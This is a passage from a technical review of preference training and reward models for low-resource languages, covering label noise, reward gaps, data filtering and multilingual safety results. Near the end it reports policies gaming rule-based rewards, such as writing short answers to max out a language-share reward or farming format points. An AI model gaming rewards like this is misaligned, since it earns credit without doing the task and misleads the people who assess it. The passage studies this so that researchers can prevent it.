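Lin and colleagues report that, with 100 preference pairs in the target language, their models achieved win rates up to 33.4% better than those of baselines trained on the same number of target-language pairs, though the typical gain is smaller. They tested models with 270 million and 7 billion parameters, and the advantage persisted with more than 1,000 pairs. A hundred pairs may achieve much less in Bodo than in Romanian, which has plenty of text, because a base model still has to learn Bodo itself as well as what people prefer.

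Their mathematical analysis shows what the method needs from its training languages. It assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of features, and it limits the expected distance between the learned starting point and the ideal one:

expected distance ≤ 2ασ / m

Here σ measures how much the languages differ in how they would change the weights, so the guarantee weakens as the languages' preferences diverge. The value of m is larger when the preferred and rejected answers within each language differ in many ways, and it falls to zero if some feature never differs between them in any one language.

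For example, if Korean honorifics were a separate feature, including English among the training languages would make m zero, and the formula would guarantee nothing. Real reward models don't fit this setup exactly, but the result suggests that adding languages doesn't replace the need for varied pairs within each language.

### How many pairs are enough

None of these studies gives a minimum number of pairs per language. Lin and colleagues chose 100 to represent extreme scarcity. The mR3 judge improved in languages with no training examples, while Zubiaga and colleagues used 100,000 per language without testing whether fewer would be enough.

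There is probably no single minimum number of preference pairs per language, because the number depends on what the model has to learn from them. A base model that is already good at Basque may need only a few examples to learn how to apply a rubric to Basque answers. To learn which greetings suit an elderly relative, it needs pairs that contain such greetings, and a thousand pairs about maths won't help.

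A team can estimate how many preference pairs it needs for a language by training on 50, 100, 200 and 400 native-speaker pairs and checking whether accuracy is still rising. Testing requires separate pairs, which can outnumber the training pairs. If the reward model is right about 75% of the time, measuring its accuracy to within about 4 points takes about 400 test pairs.

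## Wrong labels, uneven reward gaps and filtering

The number of preference pairs a team needs in a language also depends on how many labels are wrong. Tired labellers make mistakes, judge models score answers incorrectly, and translation can make the preferred answer worse than the rejected one. Random errors weaken the signal a reward model learns from, while systematic errors can teach it a false preference.

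### Random errors

Suppose that careful speakers would prefer answer A to answer B with probability p, and that random mistakes then flip a share e of the labels. A label favours A if a speaker preferred A and no mistake occurred, or if a speaker preferred B and a mistake reversed the label. The reward model therefore learns

learned p = (1 − e)p + e(1 − p)

With p at 0.9 and e at 0.2, this is 0.72 + 0.02 = 0.74. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the reward gap is log(p / (1 − p)), so it falls from 2.20 to 1.05 when the probability drops from 0.9 to 0.74.

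The reward model still ranks A above B if fewer than half the labels are wrong, but the smaller reward gap changes the policy less. When β is 1, the ideal policy's odds of writing A rather than B are 9 times the reference model's if the labels are correct, and 2.8 times if 20% are wrong.

Wrong labels also make close pairs harder to rank. When p is near 0.5, it already takes many labels to establish which answer is better. Random flips multiply the distance between p and 0.5 by 1 − 2e, but labels vary about as much as before, so the information in each label is multiplied by (1 − 2e)². With 20% of labels wrong, this factor is 0.36, so a team needs 1/0.36, or about 2.8 times as many labels.

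| Wrong labels | A true p of 0.9 becomes | Reward gap | Labels needed for close pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.90 | 2.20 | 1 times |
| 5% | 0.86 | 1.82 | 1.2 times |
| 10% | 0.82 | 1.52 | 1.6 times |
| 20% | 0.74 | 1.05 | 2.8 times |
| 30% | 0.66 | 0.66 | 6.3 times |
| 40% | 0.58 | 0.32 | 25 times |

### Errors that lean one way

Suppose that in 20% of pairs the labeller ignores quality and picks the answer that reads more like English. Answer A is idiomatic, answer B follows English wording, and careful speakers would prefer A with a probability of 0.6. The labeller then picks A with a probability of only 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48, so the reward model learns that B is better. If 20% of the labels were instead flipped at random, the probability would be 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.56, and the model would still learn that A is better.

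Collecting more labels doesn't remove this error. Going from 100 labels to 10,000 reduces the standard error of the estimate from 0.05 to 0.005, but the estimate still centres on 0.48, so the reward model becomes more likely to learn the wrong ranking. When two answers are equally good, it learns to score the more English-like one 0.41 higher, and a policy can gain that extra reward on every prompt.

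Preference data for low-resource languages is particularly prone to such errors, because a single translation system or judge model often produces all of it. A team can check for bias by asking native speakers to relabel a sample. If the labels are wrong much more often when they favour the more English-like answer, the errors aren't random.

### Why reward gaps differ between languages

Different error rates are enough to produce different reward gaps. If 5% of German labels and 30% of Bodo labels are wrong, the same true preference of 0.9 gives a gap of 1.82 in German and 0.66 in Bodo. But a small gap doesn't prove that the labels are wrong.

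Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *MPO*, measured gaps in three chat models. They took 100 harmful English requests, each with a safe and an unsafe answer, and machine-translated them into five languages. Instead of using a separate reward model, they scored each answer by the chat model's own average log-probability per token:

gap = log π(safe | x) / tokens in safe answer − log π(unsafe | x) / tokens in unsafe answer

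They also gave the models the harmful requests and measured the attack success rate, which is the share of replies that weren't meaningful refusals.

| Language | Llama 3.1 8B, gap | Llama 3.1 8B, attack success | Gemma 2 9B, gap | Gemma 2 9B, attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1.58 | 9% | 2.32 | 0% |
| Arabic | 0.60 | 15% | 0.76 | 4% |
| Chinese | 0.36 | 22% | 0.69 | 9% |
| Korean | 0.29 | 50% | 0.44 | 14% |
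| Bengali | 0.04 | 55% | 0.42 | 24% |
| Swahili | 0.05 | 57% | 0.41 | 26% |

Attacks succeeded more often in languages with smaller gaps, and the third model, Qwen2.5 7B, followed nearly the same pattern. But the pattern depends on how researchers measure the gap. In an appendix, *MPO* repeats the test with DPO's implicit reward, which makes Llama's gap larger in Bengali (32.2) than in English (27.0). Zhao and colleagues attribute this partly to length, which DPO's measure doesn't adjust for, and partly to the reference model. Developers rarely publish the version of a chat model from just before preference training, so the researchers had to use the base model.

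The reward gaps in Bengali and Swahili are probably small because the models are weaker in these languages, more than because the labels are worse. The labels came from the same English pairs in every language, so they would be worse only if translation changed which answer was safe. Qwen2.5 often gave irrelevant replies in both languages, and these count as successful attacks, so its 98% attack success rate in Swahili partly reflects poor comprehension of the requests.

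Tokenizers can also shrink the gap when log-probabilities are divided by the number of tokens. Suppose the safe answer has a total log-probability of −20, the unsafe one has −60, and each has 20 tokens. The gap is 2. If a tokenizer splits their Bengali versions into 80 tokens each and the totals stay the same, the gap is only 0.5. *CAPO* (Pokharel, Tao and Agrawal, 2025) leaves out this length adjustment because it is unfair to languages that are split into more tokens. Zhao and colleagues consider it essential because unsafe answers tend to be longer than refusals.

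Sometimes the two answers are very similar. Pokharel and colleagues show a correctly labeled pair of German translations that differ in only one word. The preferred translation uses *Verräter* ("traitor"), while the other leaves *Turncoat* in English.

Native speakers can help distinguish these causes by relabelling pairs with small reward gaps. If they confidently reject the original labels, the labels are wrong. If they confidently agree with them, the model probably hasn't learned enough to distinguish the two responses. If they hesitate or split evenly, the small gap may be correct.

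### Training towards the English gap

Zhao and colleagues' training method, also called MPO, tries to give other languages the same gaps as English. Its loss is

loss = (β × target-language gap − English gap)² + (change in the English representation)²

A frozen copy of the model supplies the English gap for each pair. With β at 1 and Llama's average gaps of 1.58 in English and 0.04 in Bengali, the first term is 2.37. Training makes the safe Bengali answer more likely and the unsafe one less likely until the gaps match. If the Bengali gap exceeds the English gap, training reduces it. The appendix's claim that training would preserve or widen it is wrong. The second term keeps the model's internal representation of English prompts close to the original.

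A wrong label that appears in both languages doesn't affect this loss, because swapping the two answers changes the sign of both gaps and leaves the square of their difference the same. In effect, the model's preference in English replaces the label, so the method copies any mistake in that preference. It also can't repair a pair in which translation has changed which answer is better.

The researchers trained each model on 100 pairs in each of seven languages. In each pair, the preferred answer was the model's own refusal and the rejected one came from a safety dataset. They then tested the models on MultiJail, a set of harmful requests that native speakers had translated. The table gives the success rates of attacks on Llama 3.1.

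| Training method | English | Bengali | Swahili | Average of six languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.6% | 49.5% | 37.8% | 31.9% |
| DPO | 6.4% | 22.9% | 37.1% | 14.7% |
| rDPO | 15.2% | 50.8% | 56.8% | 33.3% |
| ORPO | 9.5% | 18.7% | 21.3% | 11.5% |
| MPO | 2.2% | 12.4% | 10.8% | 5.5% |

The paper gives MPO's average as 5.98%, but its figures for the six languages average 5.5%. On Gemma 2, which was safer to begin with, MPO lowered the average from 11.0% to 6.8%, while DPO barely changed it. Llama's general chat scores in the six target languages stayed about the same after MPO training.

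DPO helped much less in Swahili than in Bengali. *Language Chain in Alignment* (2026) also found that preference training could make models worse in low-resource languages. Llama 3 8B did particularly badly in Bengali, where it performed worse after preference training than with supervised fine-tuning alone.

The poor result for rDPO is instructive. This variant of DPO corrects for a known share e of random flips:

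loss = ((1 − e) × loss with the given label − e × loss with the reversed label) / (1 − 2e)

Averaged over random flips, this equals the loss with correct labels. But a refusal usually remains safer than a harmful answer even when both are badly translated, so these data probably contain few flipped labels. Their main flaw is more likely bad wording, which rDPO doesn't correct. For the same reason, MPO's good results are stronger evidence that it can cope with poor translations than that it can cope with wrong labels.

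The quality of the target gap matters a lot. Average attack success was 17.0% when the Arabic gap replaced the English one as the target, but 58.2% with the Bengali gap, which was worse than no training. The Bengali gap is near zero, so using it as the target teaches the model to treat safe and unsafe answers alike.

English works as a target here because, as Zhao and colleagues argue, refusing a dangerous request is right in every language. Where the right answer depends on local custom, as with Korean honorifics, training towards the English reward gap could erase a correct preference.

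### Keeping pairs on which languages agree

Teams can also remove doubtful pairs before training. Li, Vu and colleagues (2026), in *CONGRAD*, keep pairs that would change the model in a direction that suits all the training languages. They tested this on Llama 3 8B and Gemma 2 2B:

1. Take 1,000 English prompts, divide them among ten languages and machine-translate all but the English share. Each language has 100 prompts.
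2. Have the model write four answers to each prompt and score them from 0 to 5, using instructions in English. Pair the highest-scoring answer with the lowest, and drop the prompt if their scores are equal.
3. Train the model on all the pairs with a version of DPO that discourages long answers. Keep a running average of each language's gradients, which show how its pairs would change the model's weights.
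4. Compare these averages. Two languages conflict if their gradients have a negative dot product, meaning that they pull partly in opposite directions. Remove the conflicting parts and add up what remains to get a consensus direction.
5. Have the updated model write and score new answers. Calculate the gradient for each new pair and keep the half in each language whose gradients point most nearly in the consensus direction.
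6. Train on these pairs and repeat, for five rounds in all.

In step 4, if language A's gradient g_A conflicts with language B's gradient g_B, the method replaces g_A with

g_A − (g_A · g_B / |g_B|²) × g_B

Suppose g_A is (1, 0) and g_B is (−0.5, 1). Their dot product is −0.5, so they conflict. The formula changes g_A to (0.8, 0.4), which no longer conflicts with g_B, and changes g_B to (0, 1). The consensus direction is the sum of the corrected gradients, (0.8, 1.4). A pair with gradient (1, 1) has a cosine similarity of 0.96 with this direction, so the filter would probably keep it. The filter would probably remove a pair with gradient (−1, 0.2), which has a similarity of −0.32.

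GPT-4o compared the trained models' answers with those of the original models. The table shows each method's average win rate over the ten languages in its best round after filtering began.

| Pairs kept | Llama 3 8B | Gemma 2 2B |
|---|---|---|
| All | 66.5% | 59.5% |
| A random half | 66.3% | 58.0% |
| Half with the preferred answer longest relative to the rejected one | 67.0% | 59.5% |
| Half with the largest gap in the model's own scores | 70.6% | 67.7% |
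| Half closest to the consensus (CONGRAD) | 73.2% | 69.2% |
| Half furthest from the consensus | 64.3% | 56.7% |

CONGRAD beat the unfiltered data by 7 to 10 points, but a simple filter on score gaps came within 3 points of CONGRAD and was slightly ahead of it on Llama in the third and fourth rounds. Much of the benefit may therefore come from dropping pairs that the model could hardly rank, rather than from resolving conflicts between languages.

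The gains extended to languages outside the training data. On Llama, CONGRAD averaged 72.6% in Hindi, Vietnamese and Russian, compared with 71.9% for the score-gap filter and 66.8% without filtering. Li and colleagues also added Latvian, Lithuanian, Slovenian and Slovak to the training languages. There CONGRAD averaged 77.9%, compared with 74.3% for the score-gap filter and 71.5% without filtering. Llama's tokenizer supports these four languages poorly, but all four have far more text than Bodo. Li and colleagues say severely low-resource languages remain an open problem.

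A greater concern is that the filter can discard valid data. In one Chinese pair about a special dinner, the preferred answer describes a family reunion with dumplings, and the rejected one describes a banquet with roast beef and gem-covered walls. Li and colleagues call this pair valid, but the filter ranked it among those most in conflict with the consensus. It did the same with an English pair about an ice cream shop slogan, because the preferred answer depended on a pun.

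A wrong label and a local preference can both conflict with the consensus, and the gradient doesn't show which is which. The filter can also miss an error that all the languages share. For example, if the model overrates English-like answers in every language, the resulting gradients agree and the filter keeps those pairs.

### Turning one judgement into several checks

Another approach is to make the scores more reliable. In *Verifying the Subjective*, Sha and Zhu (2026) replace a judge's single overall score with a structured checklist, which they test on seven kinds of subjective task in 50 low-resource languages.

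Suppose the prompt asks for a message in Swahili declining an elderly aunt's wedding invitation. "Is this a good message?" is a vague question, but a checklist can divide it into narrower ones:

- Is the whole message in Swahili?
- Does it clearly decline?
- Does it thank her for the invitation?
- Does it address her respectfully?

Sha and Zhu's checklists contain general reasoning steps and task-specific criteria. A judge model writes a critique that follows the checklist and justifies its verdicts. The reward combines reasoning quality with language consistency.

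The simplest way to combine checks is a weighted average:

reward = sum of (weight × result) / sum of weights

where a result is 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. With equal weights, a message that passes three of the four checks scores 0.75.

Sha and Zhu use such rewards in GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that compares several answers to the same prompt. It subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. If four answers score 1, 0.75, 0.75 and 0.5, their adjusted rewards are 1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41. The division also evens out reward gaps between languages, because scores half as far apart have half the standard deviation, so they produce the same adjusted rewards. But if the scores differ only because of the judge's mistakes, dividing by a small standard deviation enlarges those mistakes.

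The abstract of *Verifying the Subjective* reports "substantial improvements" in reasoning and answer quality, particularly where traditional reward models do much worse, but gives no figures.

*Soft-SVeRL*, which trains models with rewards from checklists, describes a trade-off that applies here. Averaging many verdicts can reduce noise, but partial credit can reward incomplete answers. If a verdict is wrong 20% of the time, its noise has a standard deviation of 0.4, and averaging ten such verdicts reduces this to 0.13 if the errors are independent. But if the judge is bad at assessing Swahili politeness, it may get every check about politeness wrong, and averaging won't help. Partial credit also means that a message that accepts the invitation would score 0.75 if it passed the other three checks, unless declining had a larger weight.

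*Check Your Work* (Cook, Rocktäschel and colleagues) weights its checks by variance. If larger variance means more weight, a check that every answer passes gets no weight, which is sensible because it can't separate good answers from bad. But variance is highest when half the answers pass, and a judge that guesses also passes about half. In a language the judge handles poorly, this weighting could favour the checks it applies least reliably.

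### When a filter discards too much

A filter removes some correct labels along with the wrong ones, and a team with few pairs may not be able to afford the loss. Suppose that a team has 1,000 pairs, 20% with wrong labels, and that a judge keeps only those whose label it agrees with, like the teacher filter in *mR3*. If the judge's mistakes are independent of the labelling mistakes, the value of the remaining pairs, measured in correct labels for close pairs, is

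value = (right labels − wrong labels)² / (right labels + wrong labels)

This is the number of labels times (1 − 2e)², the information factor from before.

| Judge's accuracy | Right labels kept | Wrong labels kept | Value in correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 800 | 200 | 360 |
| 60% | 480 | 80 | 286 |
| 75% | 600 | 50 | 465 |
| 90% | 720 | 20 | 662 |

Filtering with the 60% accurate judge lowers the error rate from 20% to 14%, but the team would have learned more from the unfiltered pairs. Filtering helps only if the judge is more than about 66% accurate. In *Relic*, even the reward models with the improved retriever averaged only 63% to 65% accuracy in Bodo, Santali and Manipuri.

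The calculation may overestimate how well weak judges filter preference pairs. If the same model wrote the labels and runs the filter, the filter will miss most of that model's labeling errors. A weak judge may also discard the pairs about idiom and local customs that English data can't replace.

A cut-off on score gaps has a similar problem. According to *MM-Eval*, judges tend to underrate good answers and overrate bad ones in low-resource languages. This brings the scores closer together, so a cut-off that works in English would remove many correctly ranked pairs in Swahili. Li and colleagues reduce this risk by keeping the same share of pairs in each language.

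Pokharel and colleagues keep all the pairs but give some less weight. Their loss is

loss = −log σ(β × (log π(preferred) − log π(rejected)) + α × log π(preferred) / log π(rejected))

The ratio at the end is about 1 for two nearly identical answers. With α at 2, the paper's setting, the factor 1 − P, which scales the correction, then drops from 0.5 to 0.12. The model, trained on 800 pairs of raw and human-corrected translations, ranked the corrected one higher more often than a DPO-trained model did, by 16% on average. But log-probabilities are negative, so the ratio is largest when the model gives the rejected answer a much higher probability than the chosen one. The loss therefore also reduces the weight of these pairs. This helps if the label is wrong, but not if the model misranks the answers because it is weak in the language.

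Training a model on its own answers can also limit the damage a weak judge does. In *Fluent Alignment with Disfluent Judges*, Samuel et al. (2026) did this with a Norwegian model, using answers it wrote during training. Native speakers rated its output as more fluent than that of supervised fine-tuning on machine-translated data. If the policy already writes fluently, its language needs less correction from the judge. This wouldn't help much in Bodo, where the policy's own answers may be poor.

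If a team can reach even a few native speakers, it can ask them to check the pairs a filter rejects instead of deleting those pairs. In the example above, a 90% accurate judge would flag 260 pairs, 180 of them with wrong labels. A 60% accurate judge would flag 440 pairs, and only 120 of them (27%) would have wrong labels. That is little better than the 20% that speakers would find in a random sample, which would also show how many wrong labels the judge had missed.

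## Whether a better reward model gives a better trained model

Removing wrong labels should make a reward model more accurate, but accuracy is useful only if it leads to a policy that writes better answers. Wu and colleagues found almost no correlation between a reward model's accuracy and its success in improving summaries. In the best-of-30 test, M-Prometheus 7B picked better answers than the more accurate 14B version. However, scores on *MM-Eval* tracked best-of-n rankings better than scores on other benchmarks did.

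### Why accuracy can mislead

Reinforcement learning steers a policy towards any answers the reward model overrates. These answers may be too rare to affect the reward model's benchmark score but still become common in the trained policy's output.

Suppose that 1% of a policy's answers to Swahili prompts are in English, and that the reward model's only mistake is to score these above all the others. It ranks 98% of random pairs correctly. Yet best-of-16 returns an English answer 15% of the time, because that is how often at least one of the 16 is in English, and best-of-64 returns one 47% of the time. Training can have an even stronger effect. If an English answer scores 1 point higher than a Swahili one, the ideal policy multiplies the odds of the English answer relative to the Swahili one by e^(1/β), which is 7.4 when β is 0.5 and about 22,000 when β is 0.1.

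M-RewardBench wouldn't reveal this mistake, because both answers in nearly every pair are in the same language. Its answers also come from models that weren't trained with the reward model being tested, so they show few of the ways a policy might learn to exploit it.

Accuracy can also understate how useful a reward model is. Some of the model's mistakes may involve answers that the policy would never write, and others may push the policy in different directions on different prompts and largely cancel out.

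### Policies trained with mR3 and Nemotron

*mR3* directly compares two reward models, the 14-billion-parameter mR3 judge and Nemotron Multilingual 49B, by using each to train the chat model Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct with DPO. The training data had 78,223 preference pairs in 69 languages. About 43,000 used prompts from Aya, a multilingual collection with human annotations, about 33,000 used prompts from M-RewardBench, and the rest used maths problems. The researchers removed any prompt that resembled a question in the final tests.

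| Test of the policy | Before DPO | Trained with Nemotron | Trained with mR3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat win rate, 23 languages | 39.1% | 47.0% | 45.2% |
| Chat win rate, English only | 49.1% | 56.2% | 57.3% |
| INCLUDE, 44 languages | 65.0% | 66.1% | 68.8% |
| Olympiad maths, 38 languages | 40.2% | 42.4% | 44.0% |
| AIME 2024 maths, 55 languages | 60.8% | 63.4% | 65.9% |
| MATH100, 55 languages | 90.5% | 90.5% | 92.1% |

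The mR3 judge is almost 10 points more accurate than Nemotron on MM-Eval, but the policy trained with Nemotron won more chat comparisons across the 23 languages. The 95% confidence intervals for the win rates don't overlap (46.3% to 47.8% for the Nemotron policy and 44.4% to 45.9% for the mR3 policy). In English, the mR3 policy was slightly ahead, but the intervals overlap widely. If all 23 languages count equally, the averages outside English are about 46.6% for the Nemotron policy and 44.7% for the mR3 policy. The researchers discuss the mR3 policy's rise from 39.1% to 45.2% without mentioning that the Nemotron policy did better.

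Nemotron scored slightly higher than mR3 on MM-Eval when the reasoning questions were excluded, but lower overall. The policies trained with them show the same pattern, as Nemotron's policy did better in chat and mR3's did better in maths. A team may therefore learn more from a reward model's accuracy on benchmark tasks similar to the team's own than from its overall average. However, two reward models are too few to establish this, and they differ in size and training data.

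The chat win rates come from an automatic judge, GPT-4.1-mini, which compared each policy's answers with its own. Its own answer always came first, and judges often favour the first answer, so all the win rates are probably too low. Both trained policies had the same disadvantage, so the fixed order doesn't obviously explain why Nemotron's won more often. A bigger concern is that GPT-4.1-mini may judge some of the 23 languages badly, and no native speakers rated the policies' answers.

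Both reward models improved the policy's chat win rate by 6 to 8 points, and the choice between them made a difference of less than 2 points.

### An early failure with translated preferences

Both of those reward models are fairly accurate, but Shen, Tan and colleagues (2024) used a much weaker one in *The Language Barrier*. They used NLLB 1.3B to translate HH-RLHF, an English dataset of preferences about helpful and harmless answers. They worked in five high-resource languages (English, Chinese, Spanish, Portuguese and French) and five low-resource ones (Hausa, Igbo, Kamba, Halh Mongolian and Urdu).

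The researchers first fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on good answers in all ten languages. They then trained a scalar reward model on the translated pairs and used it to train the fine-tuned model with PPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm. Finally, they gave the resulting model harmful requests, translated its replies into English, and had GPT-4 classify each reply as irrelevant, harmful or a refusal. The harmful rate is the share of relevant replies that were harmful.

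| Model | High-resource, relevant | High-resource, harmful rate | Low-resource, relevant | Low-resource, harmful rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 33.0% | 77.4% | 24.8% | 80.4% |
| After fine-tuning | 37.8% | 57.4% | 28.2% | 70.6% |
| After reinforcement learning | 33.8% | 66.0% | 23.6% | 78.0% |

Reinforcement learning undid much of the benefit of fine-tuning. The reward model ranked 63.3% of pairs correctly in the high-resource languages but only 49.4% in the low-resource ones, which is no better than guessing. Shen and colleagues suspect this weakness explains the poor results.

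The reward model's accuracy can't be the whole explanation. The harmful rate rose by 8.6 points in the high-resource languages, where the reward model was better than chance, and by 7.4 points in the low-resource languages. Combining the two measures shows that the policy mostly replaced refusals with irrelevant text. In the high-resource languages, roughly 22 of every 100 replies were harmful both before and after reinforcement learning, but refusals fell from 16 to 11. In the low-resource languages, harmful replies fell slightly, from 20 to 18, and refusals fell from 8 to 5.

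Shen and colleagues trained on balanced data across languages, yet the high-resource languages benefited more. They attribute this to the base model's pretraining, which included little text in the low-resource languages. But the data may not have been equally good in every language, since NLLB probably translated into Kamba less well than into French.

As further evidence, they fine-tuned ALMA, a version of Llama 2 with extra multilingual pretraining. Its harmful rate was 2.4 points lower than the fine-tuned Llama 2's in the low-resource languages, but it was lower by the same amount in the high-resource languages, so the gap between the two groups stayed at 13.2 points.

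Later work supports part of their explanation. *Relic* found that newer reward models still performed close to chance in Bodo and Santali. But safety training can work even when pretraining is weak, since *MPO* greatly reduced successful attacks in Swahili without a separate reward model.

### Choosing among the policy's own answers

Zhang and colleagues had more success with the English-trained Skywork reward model. Their method, CROCO, works as follows:

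1. Machine-translate 20,000 English prompts into Danish, Dutch, French, German, Italian and Spanish.
2. Have the policy write 64 answers to each prompt in each language, and score them with the reward model.
3. Use the highest-scoring answer as the preferred one. For the rejected one, pick the answer whose score is closest to two standard deviations below the average.
4. Train the policy on these pairs with DPO.

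If the scores average 5 and have a standard deviation of 2, the rejected answer is the one nearest to 1. In earlier experiments in English, this worked better than rejecting the worst answer.

The gains on EuroEval, a set of tests of reading, knowledge and language skills, were small. Training on all seven languages together raised EuroLLM 9B's score by an average of 0.4 points and the smaller aya-3B's by 0.1. The text says aya-3B improved in 11 of 14 settings, but the results table shows 7. Supervised fine-tuning on the translated data in all seven languages lowered both models' scores in every language, by 3.8 to 11.3 points.

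In chat, the size of the gain depended on the judge. With Qwen3.6 as the judge, the trained EuroLLM beat the original in all seven languages, with length-adjusted win rates of 54% to 58%. For aya-3B, the win rates were 56% to 66%. With Magistral as the judge, the win rates fell to 51% to 57% for EuroLLM and 47% to 55% for aya-3B. Qwen3.6 is the more accurate judge on M-RewardBench, but the Skywork reward model was built on a model from the same family, so the two may share some preferences.

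Zhang and colleagues also trained EuroLLM separately in Galician, Irish, Maltese and Welsh, and the trained model beat the original in all four. This is encouraging, given that the reward model had no preference data in those languages. However, no native speakers rated the answers, so the trained model may organise its answers better without writing better Irish, for example.

When researchers combine answers from several languages, the preferred answer can be in a different language from the rejected one. Zhang and colleagues tested which of the two languages the prompt should be in. Using the preferred answer's language improved or maintained EuroLLM's scores in every language except Italian. Using the rejected answer's language, or picking one of the two at random, lowered scores in most languages, by up to 4.7 points in French. This is probably because pairing a French prompt with a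 preferred German answer teaches the policy to reply to French in German.

The researchers conclude that the policy should learn from its own answers, but the evidence is thin. EuroLLM gained an average of 0.4 points when trained on pairs of its own answers and 0.2 points when trained on pairs of aya-3B's answers, but Danish improved more with aya-3B's.

### Ranking English and translated answers together

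*Language Chain in Alignment* describes a version of DPO called CRPO, which uses translated preference pairs and ranks four answers to each prompt. For a Swahili prompt, the order is:

1. the preferred answer in Swahili
2. the preferred answer in English
3. the rejected answer in Swahili
4. the rejected answer in English

The loss is a weighted sum of the Bradley-Terry losses for all six pairs among these answers, using implicit rewards as scores. A pair gets more weight if its two answers have very different assigned values or if the policy currently ranks them next to each other. Another term makes the preferred Swahili answer more likely. The order places a good English answer above a bad Swahili one, which someone who can't read English might dispute.

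The researchers used GPT-5 to translate 3,000 English preference pairs into each of five languages. They compared CRPO with ordinary DPO on the same data, and GPT-5 judged both against models trained only with supervised fine-tuning. The table shows length-adjusted win rates, so a rate below 50% means preference training made the model worse.

| Base model | Swahili, DPO | Swahili, CRPO | Bengali, DPO | Bengali, CRPO |
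|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 38.6% | 44.1% | 34.9% | 37.5% |
| Llama 3 8B | 46.2% | 61.8% | 34.8% | 53.9% |
| Mistral 7B | 28.0% | 50.8% | 24.6% | 48.7% |

DPO made all three models worse in both languages, although it helped in Chinese, Indonesian and Korean. CRPO did better in every case but still left Llama 2 worse than before. The labels were the same for all three models, so Llama 3's better results fit Shen and colleagues' view that the base model limits what preference training can do. GPT-5 translated the training data and judged the answers, so it may have favoured answers in the style of its own translations.

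### A judge with the English solution

Mathematics provides a cleaner test of whether better judgements lead to a better policy, because a program can check the final answers. Sutawika, Swamy and colleagues (2026), in *Gained In Translation*, trained Qwen2.5 7B in 18 languages, first on translated solutions and then with reinforcement learning. For each prompt, the policy wrote eight answers, and each answer received

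reward = correct answer + correct format + correct language + share of comparisons won

Simple rules set each of the first three terms to 1 or 0. For the fourth, GPT-4o-mini compared every pair of answers in both orders. It had no special training as a judge, but it saw a reference solution in English and chose the answer closer to it, which is easier than judging Swahili reasoning without a reference. The judge could still distort the reward, because a wrong answer that won all seven comparisons would score the same as a right answer that lost all of them.

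Adding the judge raised average accuracy across four tests from 57.8% to 61.9%. The gains were all in maths. Accuracy fell slightly in reading and general knowledge, which weren't part of the training.

Sutawika and colleagues repeated the training with the same judge but without the reference solution, to measure the solution's value. They also tested the judge on answers that combined reasoning from one response with a final answer from another.

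| Test | Judge with the English solution | Judge without it |
|---|---|---|
| Right reasoning and answer against wrong reasoning and answer | 85.8% | 76.4% |
| Right against wrong reasoning, both with the right answer | 77.2% | 81.1% |
| Right against wrong reasoning, both with a wrong answer | 59.9% | 46.5% |
| Accuracy of the trained policy, average of four tests | 64.6% | 63.5% |

The reference solution made the judge 9 points more accurate at choosing between right and wrong solutions, but the policy improved by only 1.1 points. The rules for correctness, format and language already supplied much of the reward, so a better judge could add less. A chat policy without such rules would depend more on its judge.

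A poor judge can also cancel the benefit. In *Think Natively*, where the judge also saw an English solution, results were worse with a small judge than with no judge, but better with a large one.

### When a program can check the answers

Reinforcement learning can work well in low-resource languages if the reward is reliable. In *GRPO Beyond English*, Dobler, Scozzafava and colleagues (2026) trained nine models, with up to 8 billion parameters, on 62 kinds of automatically generated puzzle, without a learned reward model. The reward was 1 point for a correct answer, plus half a point for the right format and half a point for reasoning in the chosen language. They trained each model separately in each of 11 languages and once on all 11 together.

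The table shows how many percentage points the models gained on new puzzles of the same kinds when the training rewarded reasoning in English.

| Test language | Trained in that language | Trained in the best other language | Trained in English | Trained in all 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | 25.6 | 24.6 (Spanish) | 21.8 | 23.2 |
| Telugu | 31.2 | 23.1 (Bengali) | 18.9 | 22.6 |
| Swahili | 32.2 | 20.5 (Telugu) | 17.3 | 20.7 |

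Training in the test language made little difference in French, where training on Spanish puzzles worked almost as well. In Swahili, it produced a gain nearly 12 points larger than training in the best other language did. The models improved more in Swahili and Telugu than the 25.9 points they gained in English after English training, so limited pretraining doesn't prevent large gains.

These results are weak evidence about writing, though, because the models reasoned in English and needed Swahili mainly to understand the puzzles. Some of the advantage may also come from learning the fixed wording of the training puzzles. Bengali training raised Bengali accuracy clearly more than Thai training did on the kinds of puzzle in the training data, but on other kinds the gains were almost the same, at 9.2 and 9.1 points.

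Training in one language also sometimes severely reduced performance in other languages on tasks outside the training data. A team that tests a policy only in its training language would miss these losses.

### Exploiting a reward model in one language

None of these experiments directly shows a policy exploiting a learned reward model's weakness in a particular language, for example by switching languages or padding its answers. The clearest cases of exploitation involve rewards computed by simple rules. Sutawika and colleagues initially rewarded the share of a response that was in the target language, and the policy learned to write short responses to reach 100%. They solved this by giving a fixed reward to any response that was more than 70% in the target language.

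Dobler and colleagues had a similar problem in early runs with low-resource languages, where training collapsed or the model focused too much on the format reward. A model that rarely solves a Swahili puzzle can still earn points for formatting its answer correctly. They prevented this by giving the format reward only for correct answers. They also cite earlier work in which models trained with checkable rewards drifted towards reasoning in English, whatever the language of the prompt. Those answers are still correct, so the drift fails an unstated requirement rather than exploiting a flaw in the reward.

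For learned reward models, the evidence is indirect. The MENLO judges' scores showed more than twice the improvement that native speakers' ratings did, but the gap could reflect generous scoring as well as the trained model exploiting the judges.

*Language Chain in Alignment* scored its trained policies' answers with the Skywork reward model and also used GPT-5 to compare them with the original model's answers. In Chinese, Indonesian and Korean, the two methods agreed on whether preference training had helped in 26 of 27 cases. In Swahili, they agreed in only 6 of 9. In the other three, Skywork's average score rose even though GPT-5 preferred the original model's answers. The two methods used different prompts, and GPT-5 may have been wrong. The policies also weren't trained on Skywork's scores, so they couldn't have learned to exploit the reward model. But the results hint that a policy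 trained on those scores in Swahili might get higher scores without writing better answers.

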